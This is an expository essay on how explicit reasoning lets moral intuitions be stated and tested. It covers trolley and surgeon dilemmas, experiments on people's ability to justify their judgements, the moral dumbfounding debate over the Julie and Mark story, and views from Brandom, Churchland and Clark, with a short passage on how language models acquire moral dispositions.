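# How explicit reasoning makes moral intuitions open to statement, examination and debate

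## What is a moral intuition, and what can reason do with it?

A moral intuition is a moral judgement that comes to mind without conscious steps of reasoning. Someone who sees a man torturing a cat judges that the man is doing wrong, without working this out from other beliefs. People usually make such judgements before they can say why, and sometimes they never find a reason that satisfies them. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about how far to trust these judgements, and about whether explicit reasoning can put them into words, check them, correct them, and give people who disagree something to argue about. Psychologists have studied the same questions with experiments, and more recently researchers have begun to ask them about language models.

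### Intuitions, dispositions and principles

Jeff McMahan, in *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics*, describes an intuition as a spontaneous moral judgement, usually about a particular act, person or problem. It is spontaneous in that the person does not infer it from other things she believes, so the same belief can be an intuition for one person and a conclusion for another. For example, the belief that killing adults is generally wrong is an intuition if it strikes you at once, but an inference if you generalised from particular killings you judged wrong. A spontaneous judgement can still take long study to form when the case is complicated, much as a viewer may need to study a complicated painting before knowing whether she likes it.

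Under this definition, intuitions need not be innate or true. A religious upbringing shapes them, and commitment to a moral theory does so more slowly. McMahan thinks it is untenable to believe, as some older philosophers did, that people have an infallible faculty of moral perception, because intuitions differ so much from person to person and some plainly come from prejudice or self-interest.

An intuition is a single event, while a moral disposition is a lasting tendency to judge or act in a certain way across cases, whether or not the person can describe it. One of McMahan's examples shows the difference. Killing a dog seems worse than killing a lizard, apparently because the dog loses more by dying. Yet killing someone in the prime of life does not seem worse than killing an elderly person with few years left, although the younger victim loses more. Many people must judge this way without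 ever having noticed the pattern.

A person's operative principle is the rule that best describes how her judgements vary from case to case, whether or not she knows it. Her stated principle is the rule she gives when asked to justify a judgement. The two may differ.

Explicit reasoning is thinking carried out in stated steps that the thinker or others can inspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) defines it similarly, as a responsible attempt to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. It also recognizes tacit reasoning, which works in much the same way but without the explicit attempt, and notes that in an emergency a person may do better not to reason at all.

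### The trolley and the surgeon

A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. May he throw the switch?

In another case, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him to give up his life for the five, and he refuses. May the surgeon kill him and take his organs anyway?

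The philosopher Philippa Foot posed the puzzle in 1967, with the trolley's driver making the choice instead of the bystander. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) reported that everybody she asked said the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate. Larger samples give fairly similar results. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) reported that 90 per cent of a diverse group judged diverting the trolley permissible and 92 per cent judged the transplant wrong.

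Experimenters more often compare the trolley with a footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Like the surgeon, the person on the bridge needs the victim's body to save the five. Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, put such cases to some 5,000 people online, mostly from English-speaking countries; 89 per cent accepted turning the trolley and 11 per cent accepted the push. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas of this kind and found the same qualitative pattern everywhere, though its strength varied widely between countries. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, cites earlier research in which about four-fifths accepted the switch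 and about half accepted the push. It seems safe to say that people accept the switch more readily than the push, but not that nearly everyone rejects the push. The surgeon case might also divide people more in a wider sample than it did in Mikhail's.

The puzzle is that in both cases, one person dies and five live if the agent acts. The rule "save the greater number" would permit the surgeon to operate, and "never kill" would forbid the bystander to act. So if someone judges that the bystander may act but the surgeon may not, and gives either rule as her reason, that rule is not the principle behind her judgements.

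### Three uses of reasoning

People who cannot explain why the two cases differ need not conclude that their judgements are worthless. In *Scepticism about Intuition*, Lenman (2015) says that this inability "defines a research project", which is to look for the rationale.

The project starts by stating the difference between the two cases. Foot proposed that killing is so much worse than letting die that killing one person is worse than letting five die. The surgeon must choose between killing one person by operating and letting five die, so he may not operate. The trolley driver will kill five people if he doesn't turn and one if he does, so he may turn.

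Once the proposal is in words, people can test it. Thomson did so by replacing the driver with a bystander. A bystander who leaves the switch alone kills nobody but lets five die, just as the surgeon does, so on Foot's principle he may not touch the switch. Thomson thought he may, and she gave up the principle.

She then tried Kant's idea that one must not treat a person merely as a means, and made it definite enough to check. Her test was whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just before the agent acted. The surgeon could not, since he needs the young man's organs, but the bystander could, so the principle fits both cases. She then changed the trolley case so that the side track loops back to the main line, and the trolley would return and hit the five if the one man's heavy body did not stop it. In this version the bystander does need the man he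 kills. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, so the principle, at least in its simple form, failed as Foot's had.

The loop is a shaky counterexample, though, because it rests on a judgement that not everyone shares. Thomson admitted that some people are less comfortable with the case. When Hauser and colleagues tried a looped track, 55 per cent accepted turning the trolley if the man's body would stop it, against 72 per cent if a heavy object behind him would stop it. So using the man as a means seems to matter to a fair number of people, though it cannot by itself explain a gap as wide as the one between the trolley and the surgeon. The loop refutes the simple principle only for people who share Thomson's verdict, and a large minority don't.

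A principle can fit someone's judgements very well and still pick out something that does not matter, so the two need separate tests, which people easily confuse. In another experiment, Hauser and colleagues found that people judge harm by physical contact worse than the same harm without contact. Whether touching the victim *should* count against an act is a moral question that no survey can answer. Lenman, following the philosopher Selim Berker, argues that anyone who dismisses a reaction as mere squeamishness about harm at close quarters is relying on a moral intuition of his own, that closeness is irrelevant. Reasoning here tests one intuition against another, so it still depends on intuition.

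Explicit reasoning also helps people who disagree to discuss their intuitions. Someone who thinks the bystander must leave the switch alone learns nothing from hearing that throwing it feels all right. If she is given Foot's principle or Thomson's vanishing test, she can say which step she rejects. By 2008 Thomson herself had given up the judgement that the bystander may turn the trolley, and had come to think that the distinction between killing and letting die might make the whole problem go away. In a 2013 Tanner Lecture, the philosopher Frances Kamm examines that argument and tries to revive the problem, along with a position Thomson once held. After nearly half a century of work on the problem, the two still disagree, but each can see what the other would have to give up, which would not be possible if they had only exchanged verdicts.

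### Could reason do the job alone?

All of this starts from some moral judgements. Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the end state, in which principles and judgements about cases fit each other. A more ambitious tradition hopes to do without moral judgements as a starting point. On McMahan's account, Hobbes and Kant each began with a conception of what morality is and derived from it a method for judging particular cases, whereas Plato's Socrates worked from the beliefs people already had. The British philosopher R. M. Hare claimed in 1981 to need only "logic and the facts".

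A moral theory that doesn't rely on intuitions has a clear attraction. Peter Singer once suggested that we should assume that our particular moral judgements are left over from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that a group needed for survival long ago. If he is right, a theory built without these judgements would not inherit their faults.

But such a theory has to get its content from somewhere, and the result may not look much like morality. Richard Brandt held that an act is wrong if it would break any moral code that all fully rational people would support for their society. McMahan asks what people with no prior moral ideas would choose. Presumably they would want a code that permits killing an innocent person when this saves enough others, since each of them is more likely to be among those saved than to be the one killed. That code might well allow the surgeon to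 kill, though McMahan grants that they might care more about their autonomy than about their odds of survival. Why call this code morality rather than a set of rules that makes life comfortable for those who adopt it? Brandt could reply that morality is no more than that, and McMahan does not claim to have refuted him.

His better argument is that we have less reason for confidence in moral theories than in physical ones. We let physics overrule common sense because physical theories predict things and give us control over nature. No moral theory has comparable support, and philosophers do not even agree on what would count as support for one. In practice, people don't defer to moral theories. Hare derived from his theory a version of the Golden Rule which implied, by his own account, that remaining childless is wrong if other things are equal. Readers who meet this conclusion judge the argument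 for it as they would any other, apart from his theory. They ask whether it really matters that a person who never existed would have been glad to exist, and do not go back to check the foundations of his system.

### The comparison with grammar

People may hold firm moral judgements without knowing the rule behind them, as they do with grammar. English speakers will say "Frank is foolish" or "Frank's foolish", and "Frank is more foolish than Joe is", but never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Hardly anyone can explain why. Linguists say, roughly, that the contracted verb is too small a unit of sound to stand alone and needs another word after it. Young children follow this rule without being taught it.

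John Rawls drew the comparison in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in a passage that Hauser and colleagues take as their starting point. Describing a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical requires theoretical constructions far beyond what the speaker could explain, and Rawls expected the same to be true of our sense of justice. The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had studied moral development largely through children's justifications. If Rawls was right, that is like studying contractions by asking a child to explain them, and researchers should instead collect verdicts on well-chosen cases and work out the rule themselves.

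Mikhail did so, and proposed that people tacitly know two rules familiar to lawyers. One forbids intentional battery, which roughly means striking or cutting someone on purpose without their consent. The other is the principle of double effect, under which an act with a bad result may be permissible if the agent foresees but does not intend that result and the good outweighs it. The surgeon intends the cutting because it is how he gets the organs. The bystander foresees the workman's death but does not need it to achieve his goal. The two rules therefore yield the common verdict on both cases.

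These principles yield the judgment, but they may not be in anyone's mind. In a reply printed with Hauser and colleagues' chapter, Ron Mallon borrows an example from Shaun Nichols, who suggested that one mental process might weigh how many people would be harmed while a separate one produces an aversion to intended harm. Double effect would then describe their combined result without being part of either process. An operative principle, as defined above, only has to describe people's judgments, so this objection does not count against it. Hauser and colleagues are also looking for principles in the mind, but they agree that the descriptive work has to come first.

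The comparison with grammar breaks down over what people can do with a rule once they know it, which is the point that matters most for explicit reasoning. Learning the rule for contractions doesn't change how anyone talks, even linguists. Hauser and colleagues, who have reason to want the comparison to hold, concede that morality may be different, because people who know a principle behind their judgements may use it consciously in deciding what to do. They may also reject it. Someone who discovers that his verdicts depend on physical contact can decide that contact shouldn't matter and judge the next case differently, whereas a speaker can hardly decide that English is wrong about contractions. Rawls seems to have seen this himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he called moral theory "Socratic" because it deals with actions that self-examination shapes.

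Jesse Prinz, in another commentary on the chapter, adds further differences between morality and language. People don't go to war over whether nouns come before adjectives, but each party to a moral conflict thinks the other is mistaken. Children generally learn to speak without correction, but adults scold and punish them for moral errors. Adults can also take on new values late in life, through religious conversion for instance, without the effort of learning a second language. Hauser and colleagues answer that nobody has systematically compared learning a second morality with learning a first. This is a fair reply that weakens Prinz's point about adults, but it doesn't affect his point about error.

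### Dispositions first, reasons second?

If a stated rule can change a judgement, it matters how a learner becomes able to state one. Prinz sketches how a child might acquire moral dispositions with no reasons involved. Her parents get angry at something she does and withdraw their affection, which makes her sad. She comes to connect the sadness with the act, and she copies their anger when other children do the same thing. Prinz calls this a just-so story, and whether habits come before reasons in real upbringing is an empirical question. If the story is roughly right, we still need to know whether the child can later learn to state and examine what her judgements respond to, and whether doing so changes her judgements or only makes her better at talking about them. Trolley research offers little help so far. *Early ethics*, a 2026 study of preschool children, notes that most of this research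 has dealt with adults and very little with children.

The same question arises for a language model, a program that produces text. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing. The model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a passage, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. It eventually learns to continue almost any sort of text, including moral argument. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with the answers they want. In many cases they also let the model write its own answers and adjust it towards those that score well. Fine-tuning can give the model a stable tendency to accept some requests and refuse others, even if no example states the rule. Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought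 can influence the answer because the model produces each new word from all the text so far, but it may not describe what the answer depended on.

In one respect, the model's two stages run in a different order from the child's. A model has usually learned the vocabulary of moral reasons from a great deal of moral philosophy before fine-tuning gives it the dispositions its developers want. But that vocabulary may not be connected to its own dispositions. A model that can explain double effect well might still be unable to say which rule its own refusals follow, and if someone told it the rule, its refusals might or might not change.

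## How much of what drives a moral judgement can people put into words?

To find out whether someone can state the principle behind her judgements, a researcher first has to know what that principle is. Psychologists have often skipped this step. Kohlberg's school assumed that people had judged by the principles they cited. Jonathan Haidt, the leading critic of that tradition, asked people why incest is wrong and found that many could not say. But he did not show that their judgements followed any principle more complicated than "incest is wrong", which they could have stated easily. Cushman, Young and Hauser make both criticisms in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006). They designed their experiment to show that people's judgements followed a principle before asking anyone to state it.

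### Three principles in paired stories

They tested three principles:

- The action principle: harm that someone causes by acting is worse than equal harm that she allows by doing nothing.
- The intention principle: harm that she intends as a means to her goal is worse than equal harm that she foresees as a side effect. This is the core of double effect.
- The contact principle: harm that involves touching the victim is worse than equal harm without touching.

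Each principle had six pairs of stories that differed, as far as possible, only in the relevant feature. In one story, Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Evan does the same by pulling a lever that drops the man off the bridge. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but leaves it alone so that the man's body will slow the boxcar. Dennis pulls a lever that turns the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man in front of it there. Frank and Evan differ only in whether they touch the man, Evan and Jeff in whether they act, and Evan and Dennis in whether they intend the harm. If people consistently rate Evan's act as worse than Dennis's, their judgements depend on whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whatever reasons they give afterwards.

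The 332 people who completed the test online were 37 years old on average and mostly from the United States, Canada and Britain. A quarter had studied some moral philosophy. They rated each act or omission from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, the ratings differed as the principle predicted, by more than chance would explain. The ratings in the remaining pair, which tested contact, differed in the same direction, but by an amount that chance could explain.

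Each person then saw up to five of the pairs they had rated in line with a principle, and was asked to justify the difference in their ratings. The researchers counted a justification as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the two stories that could account for the ratings. In 95 per cent of the sufficient answers, this was the difference the researchers had in mind, though it did not have to be.

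| What the justification contained | Action pairs | Intention pairs | Contact pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sufficient reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| A reason that did not fit the person's own ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| An admission of being unsure how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| A denial that the stories differ morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| A claimed mistake, or facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

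These are shares of 526 justifications, not of people, and one answer could fall under several headings. Even so, people could usually state the action principle but usually not the intention principle, although both affected their ratings. They could usually name physical contact as the difference between cases, but a fair number then rejected it as a reason. One participant wrote that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, "but that view is hard to justify now".

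The last row of the table is harder to interpret, because someone who says she clicked the wrong button may be telling the truth. Cushman and colleagues argue that at least some of these explanations were invented, because people gave them after 9 per cent of their judgements on intention and contact pairs but only 5 per cent on action pairs. Several of the same stories appeared in more than one kind of pair, so it is unlikely that some pairs were more confusing to read. Some people seem to have made excuses because they needed to justify an awkward pattern in their judgements.

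Many people may also have had no principle to report. In four of the six intention pairs, the average gap was 0.3 of a point or less on a seven-point scale. Someone who rates Dennis a point above Evan on a whim can hardly be expected to explain it. When Cushman and colleagues repeated their analysis with the size of the gap held constant, the differences between the principles remained. With only 18 pairs this is a coarse check, but it makes it unlikely that whims explain the whole result.

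The 81 per cent for the action principle may include people who did not judge by the principle but worked it out when they saw the two stories side by side. Cushman and Greene's *The Philosopher in the Theater* describes a brain-imaging study that tried to find out whether people use the principle when they judge. A brain region involved in deliberately applying abstract rules was more active when people judged harmful omissions than when they judged harmful actions, which could mean that they were applying a rule that excuses omissions. If so, the people who excused omissions most should have shown the most activity, but the people who condemned them most did. People seem to need deliberate effort to judge an omission as harshly as an action, but not to judge it more leniently. Brain activity is indirect evidence of what someone is thinking, and Cushman and Greene claim only that the study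 found no sign that people used the rule during judgement. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a correct justification describes how the person decided.

### When almost nobody finds the principle

People stated the intention principle even less often in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), which used data from the large online survey of the trolley and footbridge cases. The researchers read the explanations of 597 people who had accepted turning the train and rejected pushing the man. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or added facts to the stories. Of the other 330 people, only 30 per cent named a factual difference between the cases and based their judgement on it, even though the researchers would have counted any difference, including the sex of the person acting.

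Some of the rest said it was a gut feeling. Others explained that turning the train saves more lives and that pushing the man is killing, without saying why we should count lives in one case but apply a ban on killing in the other. Among people who had read some moral philosophy, 41 per cent justified the difference, compared with 27 per cent of those who had not.

Pushing a man and turning a train differ in several ways, so the researchers also used the two looped-track stories. These isolate the intention principle because they differ only in whether the man's body or a heavy object behind him slows the train. When people saw both stories in one sitting, fewer than 6 per cent judged them differently, presumably because the stories looked so alike. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had seen only one of the stories and asked them about the other, about 20 weeks later on average.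 Of the 207 who replied, 68 accepted killing the man as a side effect but rejected killing him as a means. The researchers discarded 45 of their explanations because they were blank or relied on added facts. Three of the remaining 23 were sufficient. With so few answers, the true share of sufficient explanations could be anywhere from 2 to 34 per cent.

The discarded answers deserve more attention than they got. One typical added fact was that a man's body cannot stop a train, which is quite a sensible reason to reject the push. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people make up such facts because they cannot account for their judgements, and the excuses in the 2006 experiment lend this some support. But people may also disbelieve what a story tells them and judge what they think would really happen.

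### Julie and Mark

The same doubt applies to moral dumbfounding, the best-known evidence that people cannot give reasons for their moral judgements. People are dumbfounded when they stick to a moral judgement while admitting that they have no reason for it. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy described this in 2000, mainly with a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who are on holiday together in France and decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer.

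An interviewer asked students whether this was all right, then argued against whatever reasons they gave for condemning it. If they mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. If they thought the pair would suffer, the interviewer said the story ruled this out. Many ended up saying they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt concluded from such results that moral reasoning mostly defends judgements people have already made.

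The study had only 31 participants, all undergraduates at one American university, according to *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015). At first 20 per cent of them approved of what Julie and Mark did, and by the end 32 per cent did. Royzman and colleagues treat the remaining 68 per cent as the study's estimate of dumbfounding. That figure is at best an upper limit, since it includes anyone who still had a reason after the argument. Rates also vary a good deal with the story, ranging from 7 to 60 per cent across eight stories in later work by Haidt and Hersh, cited in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019).

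Royzman and colleagues suspected that people did not believe the story was harmless. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate its assurances from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the assurance that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, 25 to the assurance that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the assurance that nothing bad would come of what they did for them or those close to them.

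They then staged the interview again with 28 undergraduates. Twenty-one condemned the act, and none changed their verdict. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, most of them dropped the reasons they had given, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. They looked dumbfounded, but when the researchers asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not accept that there would be no bad consequences.

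Ten had also said that incest breaks a moral rule. An assurance that the act was harmless doesn't rebut that reason, but seven of the ten still later said they had no reason. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 people, and all of them agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless.

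The third study was designed to count the people who really had no reason for their judgement. Over a semester, 53 students judged the act in the story, said whether they believed it was harmless, and said whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong when nobody gets hurt. Fourteen believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless violations are acceptable, so their own beliefs gave them no ground for condemning it. Ten of the 14 did not condemn it, as one would expect if reasons affect moral judgements.

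Royzman and colleagues interviewed the other four. One withdrew her verdict and another gave up her view about harmless violations. A third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The last admitted the inconsistency and kept both beliefs. So the researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, which is not statistically different from zero.

### Endorsing a reason and judging by it

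McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, think this count understates how many people were dumbfounded. Four of the 53 were dumbfounded before the interviews, and an interviewer who points out your inconsistencies puts you under social pressure to remove them. Royzman and colleagues had made the same complaint about the original study.

Their main objection is that people can agree with a reason that had nothing to do with their decision. Suppose Pat decides not to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and Pat says "Exactly!" The crowd played no part in his decision, so he has endorsed a rationalisation, which is a reason offered for a judgement that it did not produce.

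So McHugh and colleagues set a stricter test. Before hearing any counterarguments, people had to explain their verdict on Julie and Mark in their own words. The researchers credited them with a reason based on harm or on a norm only if they had both stated it and endorsed it when asked about it directly. In two of the three studies, people also had to apply the harm principle consistently, by condemning boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general.

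People counted as dumbfounded if they chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" on a screen, with no interviewer present. For each test, the table shows how many people were dumbfounded out of all those who had no reason that counted under that test, including people who saw nothing wrong with the act.

| Participants | Everyone | Did not endorse a reason | Did not both state and endorse one | As before, with consistent use of the harm principle also required |
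|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) | not tested |
| 111 | 21 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 10 of 73 (14%) |
| 502 | 88 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

Nine people in the largest study counted as dumbfounded even on the lenient test, so the claim that dumbfounding hardly exists looks too strong. McHugh and colleagues also have good evidence that endorsing a reason shows little about what drives a person's judgement. In the same study, 125 people said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, but 66 of them endorsed a harm or norm principle that should have led them to condemn it, so that principle did not decide their verdict.

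The consistency test is much less convincing. Only one of the 111 people in the second study passed it, but a person can think it wrong for a brother and sister to risk their relationship without thinking that boxing is wrong. Boxers accept a familiar risk as part of a sport, and few people believe that every activity that might hurt someone is immoral. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold narrower harm principles than the one they tested. If so, people who failed the boxing question may still have judged Julie and Mark partly out of concern about harm.

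The two teams disagree largely because they mean different things by having a reason. Royzman and colleagues say a person has a reason if they believe something that would, by their own standards, justify the verdict. McHugh and colleagues also require evidence, from what people say unprompted, that the belief guided the verdict. Royzman's standard will count rationalisations as reasons, while McHugh's will miss any reason that guided a judgement but did not come to mind when the person had to write it down. Missing such reasons is a serious problem, because in the paired stories about two-thirds of the justifications for intention pairs did not state a difference that could explain the ratings.

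### What it means to have no answer

Stanley and colleagues suggest that one reason people might have had, but not stated, is that Julie and Mark risked their relationship and were lucky. We likewise condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he could have killed someone. The interviewer's reply that no harm occurred does not answer this objection, although a student under questioning might not think to say so.

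In samples of 238, 205 and 200 people, those who thought harm more likely also judged such acts more wrong, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.64 over six stories. Julie and Mark were cousins in this version, which made the verdicts less one-sided. Two of the samples also rated their disgust, which correlated more strongly with the verdict than perceived risk did in five of the six stories, so these correlations do not favour risk over emotion as an explanation.

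Stanley and colleagues' next experiment provides better evidence. Of 636 people, some read about three ways the act could have done harm, and others read about three irrelevant ways things could have gone differently, such as a holiday in Switzerland. Thinking about the possible harm raised the average wrongness rating for the cousins from 4.57 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale, and for a woman who eats flesh from a corpse from 6.11 to 6.46. So judgements of these acts respond modestly to risk. We cannot tell from the experiment whether people who were not reminded of risk already had it in mind, and the researchers did not measure dumbfounding themselves.

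Part of the confusion comes from treating two problems as one. A person might not know which feature of the case her judgement responds to, or she might know the feature but be unable to say why it matters. Many who condemn Julie and Mark have only the second problem. "Because they're brother and sister" may be an accurate account of what their judgement responds to, even though it doesn't persuade someone who sees no harm in it. Cushman and colleagues point out that people who can state the action principle might be just as unable to explain why a harmful action is worse than a harmful omission. The intention pairs show the first problem, since people's judgements follow a distinction that they can't identify when they try.

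People's failure to state the principle is good evidence that they did not consciously reason from it. They may still have judged for a reason, since their verdicts on the paired stories change with a difference that many philosophers think matters morally. Someone might judge well on such grounds for years without being able to say what they are. She might equally be responding to something like physical contact, which she would reject as a reason if she noticed it. Her failure to explain her judgement does not show which of these is happening.

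## What becomes possible once an intuition is put into words?

Someone who judges that the surgeon may not take the young man's organs has judged only that case. If a friend then tells her about the bystander and the switch, she can judge that case either way without contradicting her first verdict, because the two verdicts are about different acts. To take the discussion further, she and her friend need a statement that covers both cases.

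### Three drafts of a principle

Her first draft might be "never kill one person to save five". The word "never" extends it to cases she hasn't thought about, so her friend can draw a consequence from it: the bystander must leave the switch alone. If she thinks he may throw it, she now holds three claims that cannot all be true:

- It is always wrong to kill one person to save five.
- By throwing the switch, the bystander kills one person to save five.
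- The bystander may throw the switch.

The trolley case is a counterexample only because her draft principle allows no exceptions. If she had written "it is usually wrong", she could have treated the case as an exception and learned nothing from it. The conflict alone doesn't settle which claim she should give up. She could change her mind about the bystander, as Thomson eventually did. If she gives up the principle instead, her verdict on the surgeon may still be right, since a false principle can imply true verdicts. But she has lost her reason for that verdict, and her friend can fairly ask for another.

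She might find one by looking again at the claim that the bystander kills the workman *to* save the five. The claim is loosely true, since the act that saves them also kills him, but strictly false, because his death does nothing to save anyone. The surgeon does need the death. The word "to" was used for two different relations between a death and a rescue, which is easy to miss until someone applies the sentence to another case.

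Her second draft keeps only the strict claim that it is wrong to kill one person as a means of saving five. Her friend can now ask what counts as killing someone "as a means". The young man refused, but the workman on the side track hasn't agreed to die either, so lack of consent cannot be all that separates the cases. Thomson's vanishing test is a better candidate. We check whether the agent could still save the five if the one person weren't there, which anyone can do from the facts of the story, whatever their moral views.

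This makes the draft easy to apply to Thomson's looped track. The five would die if the one man's body didn't stop the trolley, so the draft forbids turning it. People who disagree about whether the bystander may turn the trolley can still agree that the draft forbids it. Those who think he may have to abandon the draft or rewrite it.

One possible rewrite adds "except where the track loops". It fits every verdict so far, but the only reason to think loops matter is the verdict that prompted the exception. Kamm has proposed something better. The looped trolley threatens the five twice, first head-on and then from behind. The bystander turns it to remove the first threat. He does so only because the man's body will stop the trolley on its way round, so he acts *because* it will hit the man, but Kamm argues that he need not act *in order to* make it hit him.

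She supports the distinction with a case that doesn't involve killing. A host gives a party so that everyone can have fun. The host would not give it if she had to clean up alone, but she expects that her guests will feel indebted and help. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, though making them feel indebted isn't her aim. A third draft could therefore forbid only killings in which the agent aims at the victim's involvement. The distinction is very fine for a man's life to depend on, and a reader may accept it in the party case but doubt that it matters in the railway case.

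### Stating the inferences people already make

The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of language around moves like these in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and the shorter *Articulating Reasons* (2000). He starts from the fact that people draw inferences before they can say anything about inference. Someone who hears that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton may conclude that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. She treats the step as a good one, but without words like "if" and "then" she can't say that it is. With them she can say that if one place is west of another, the other is east of it. Brandom thinks the purpose of logical words is to let people state their inferences as claims, which others can then deny or ask them to defend.

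Brandom gives words like "should" the same job in reasoning that ends in action. One of his examples is a person who sees that repeating some gossip would harm someone to no purpose, and so keeps quiet. Brandom thinks her reasoning is complete, though many philosophers would say it lacks a premise, such as a wish not to harm people. In his view, when she says that one shouldn't harm people to no purpose, she is endorsing the step she has already taken.

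"Should" also raises the question of whom the inference is good for. Brandom compares the gossip case with two others, in which the inference to opening an umbrella is good for people who want to stay dry, and the inference to wearing a tie is good for people who work at a bank. Someone who says that one shouldn't spread harmful gossip usually means that the inference is good for everyone, including people who enjoy gossip.

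The word "Boche", an old insult for Germans, carries a disputable inference. Brandom takes this example from the British philosopher Michael Dummett. People apply the word to someone because he is German, and conclude from it that he is barbarous and cruel. So a speaker who calls Hans a Boche has inferred cruelty from nationality without stating the inference. Objecting in the same vocabulary is hard, because saying "Hans is a Boche" concedes that he is cruel, and saying "Hans is not a Boche" suggests that other Germans are.

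A critic can avoid the inference by refusing to use the word. In Brandom's telling, Oscar Wilde did this in court. When counsel asked whether a passage he had written was blasphemy, he answered that blasphemy was not one of his words. The critic can then state the inference as a claim, "anyone who is German is cruel", which one kind German refutes. Some politer words in moral argument work in a similar way. Saying that the surgeon "uses" the young man describes what he does and also implies that he wrongs him. In the loop case, people disagree about whether the wrong follows from the description.

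The inference in an insult is easy to find when the word itself ties nationality to cruelty. A verdict on the trolley problem contains no such word, and people usually could not name the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect when Cushman and colleagues asked them to justify their ratings. Brandom's theory offers little help in finding the inference behind such a verdict, because it deals with what speakers commit themselves to, not with the processes that produced their judgements. Someone can therefore sincerely commit herself to a principle that her own verdicts don't follow.

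Other people may notice this before she does. Brandom allows that a person can reason alone by going through the exchange in her head. The political theorist Peter Levine, in *how intuitions relate to reasons*, accepts this but thinks people need real listeners because they are bad at seeing the implications of their own judgements on matters that affect others. He offers this as a safe generalisation without testing it, but the drafts above do show what a listener can contribute, since the friend supplied the trolley example.

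### Trained recognition and the uses of talk

Brandom models thought on stated claims, whereas the philosopher Paul Churchland, in *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of Moral Virtues*, models it on neural networks and doubts that moral knowledge consists of principles at all. As an artificial network trains, its mistakes are used to gradually adjust the strength of the connections between its simple units, until similar inputs produce similar patterns of activity. These patterns cluster around the pattern for a typical example, or prototype. A child likewise acquires prototypes of cheating or sharing from many examples and corrections, and then recognises a new act as cheating because her brain's response to it is close to the prototype. She stores this knowledge in some hundred trillion connections and can put little of it into words.

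On this view, moral argument is mostly an attempt to change how someone sees a case. A situation can activate two prototypes at once, as when a person wonders whether to tell a friend about a petty insult or spare her feelings. When two people disagree, each stresses the features that make the case resemble the prototype he favours, rather than deducing a conclusion from shared premises. In one of Churchland's examples, a woman's obligations depend on whether the listener comes to see an embryo as a clump of cells or as a tiny person.

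Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, agreed with much of Churchland's account of moral skill but thought it neglected what moral talk is for. In *Connectionism, Moral Cognition, and Collaborative Problem Solving* (1996), he argued that moral rules are more like signposts for people working out a problem together than failed attempts to summarise what a skilled person knows. For example, the members of a hospital ethics committee cannot inspect one another's prototypes, but they can agree for the moment that patients must consent and see which proposals this rules out. Clark developed this view in *Word and Action* (2000), arguing that moral thought depends on the interplay between know-how learned from examples and the use of language.

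Wheeler explains in *Is Language the Ultimate Artefact?* that Clark regards the brain as essentially a device for completing patterns, and language as an external tool that extends what the brain can do, much as scissors extend what hands can do. The standard example is written arithmetic. Few people can add a long column of large numbers in their heads, but pencil and paper reduce the task to small sums they already know.

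Clark cites an experiment with chimpanzees that suggests how labels could also help with comparisons. The animals had learned to match one plastic token with pairs of identical objects and another with pairs of different objects. They could then judge that a pair of identical cups shows the same relation as a pair of identical shoes, a task on which chimpanzees without such training generally fail. In Clark's view, the tokens let them treat a relation as a simple object and compare one token with another. The phrase "killing as a means" may similarly let people compare the surgeon and loop cases in that one respect and ignore the trains and the operating theatre.

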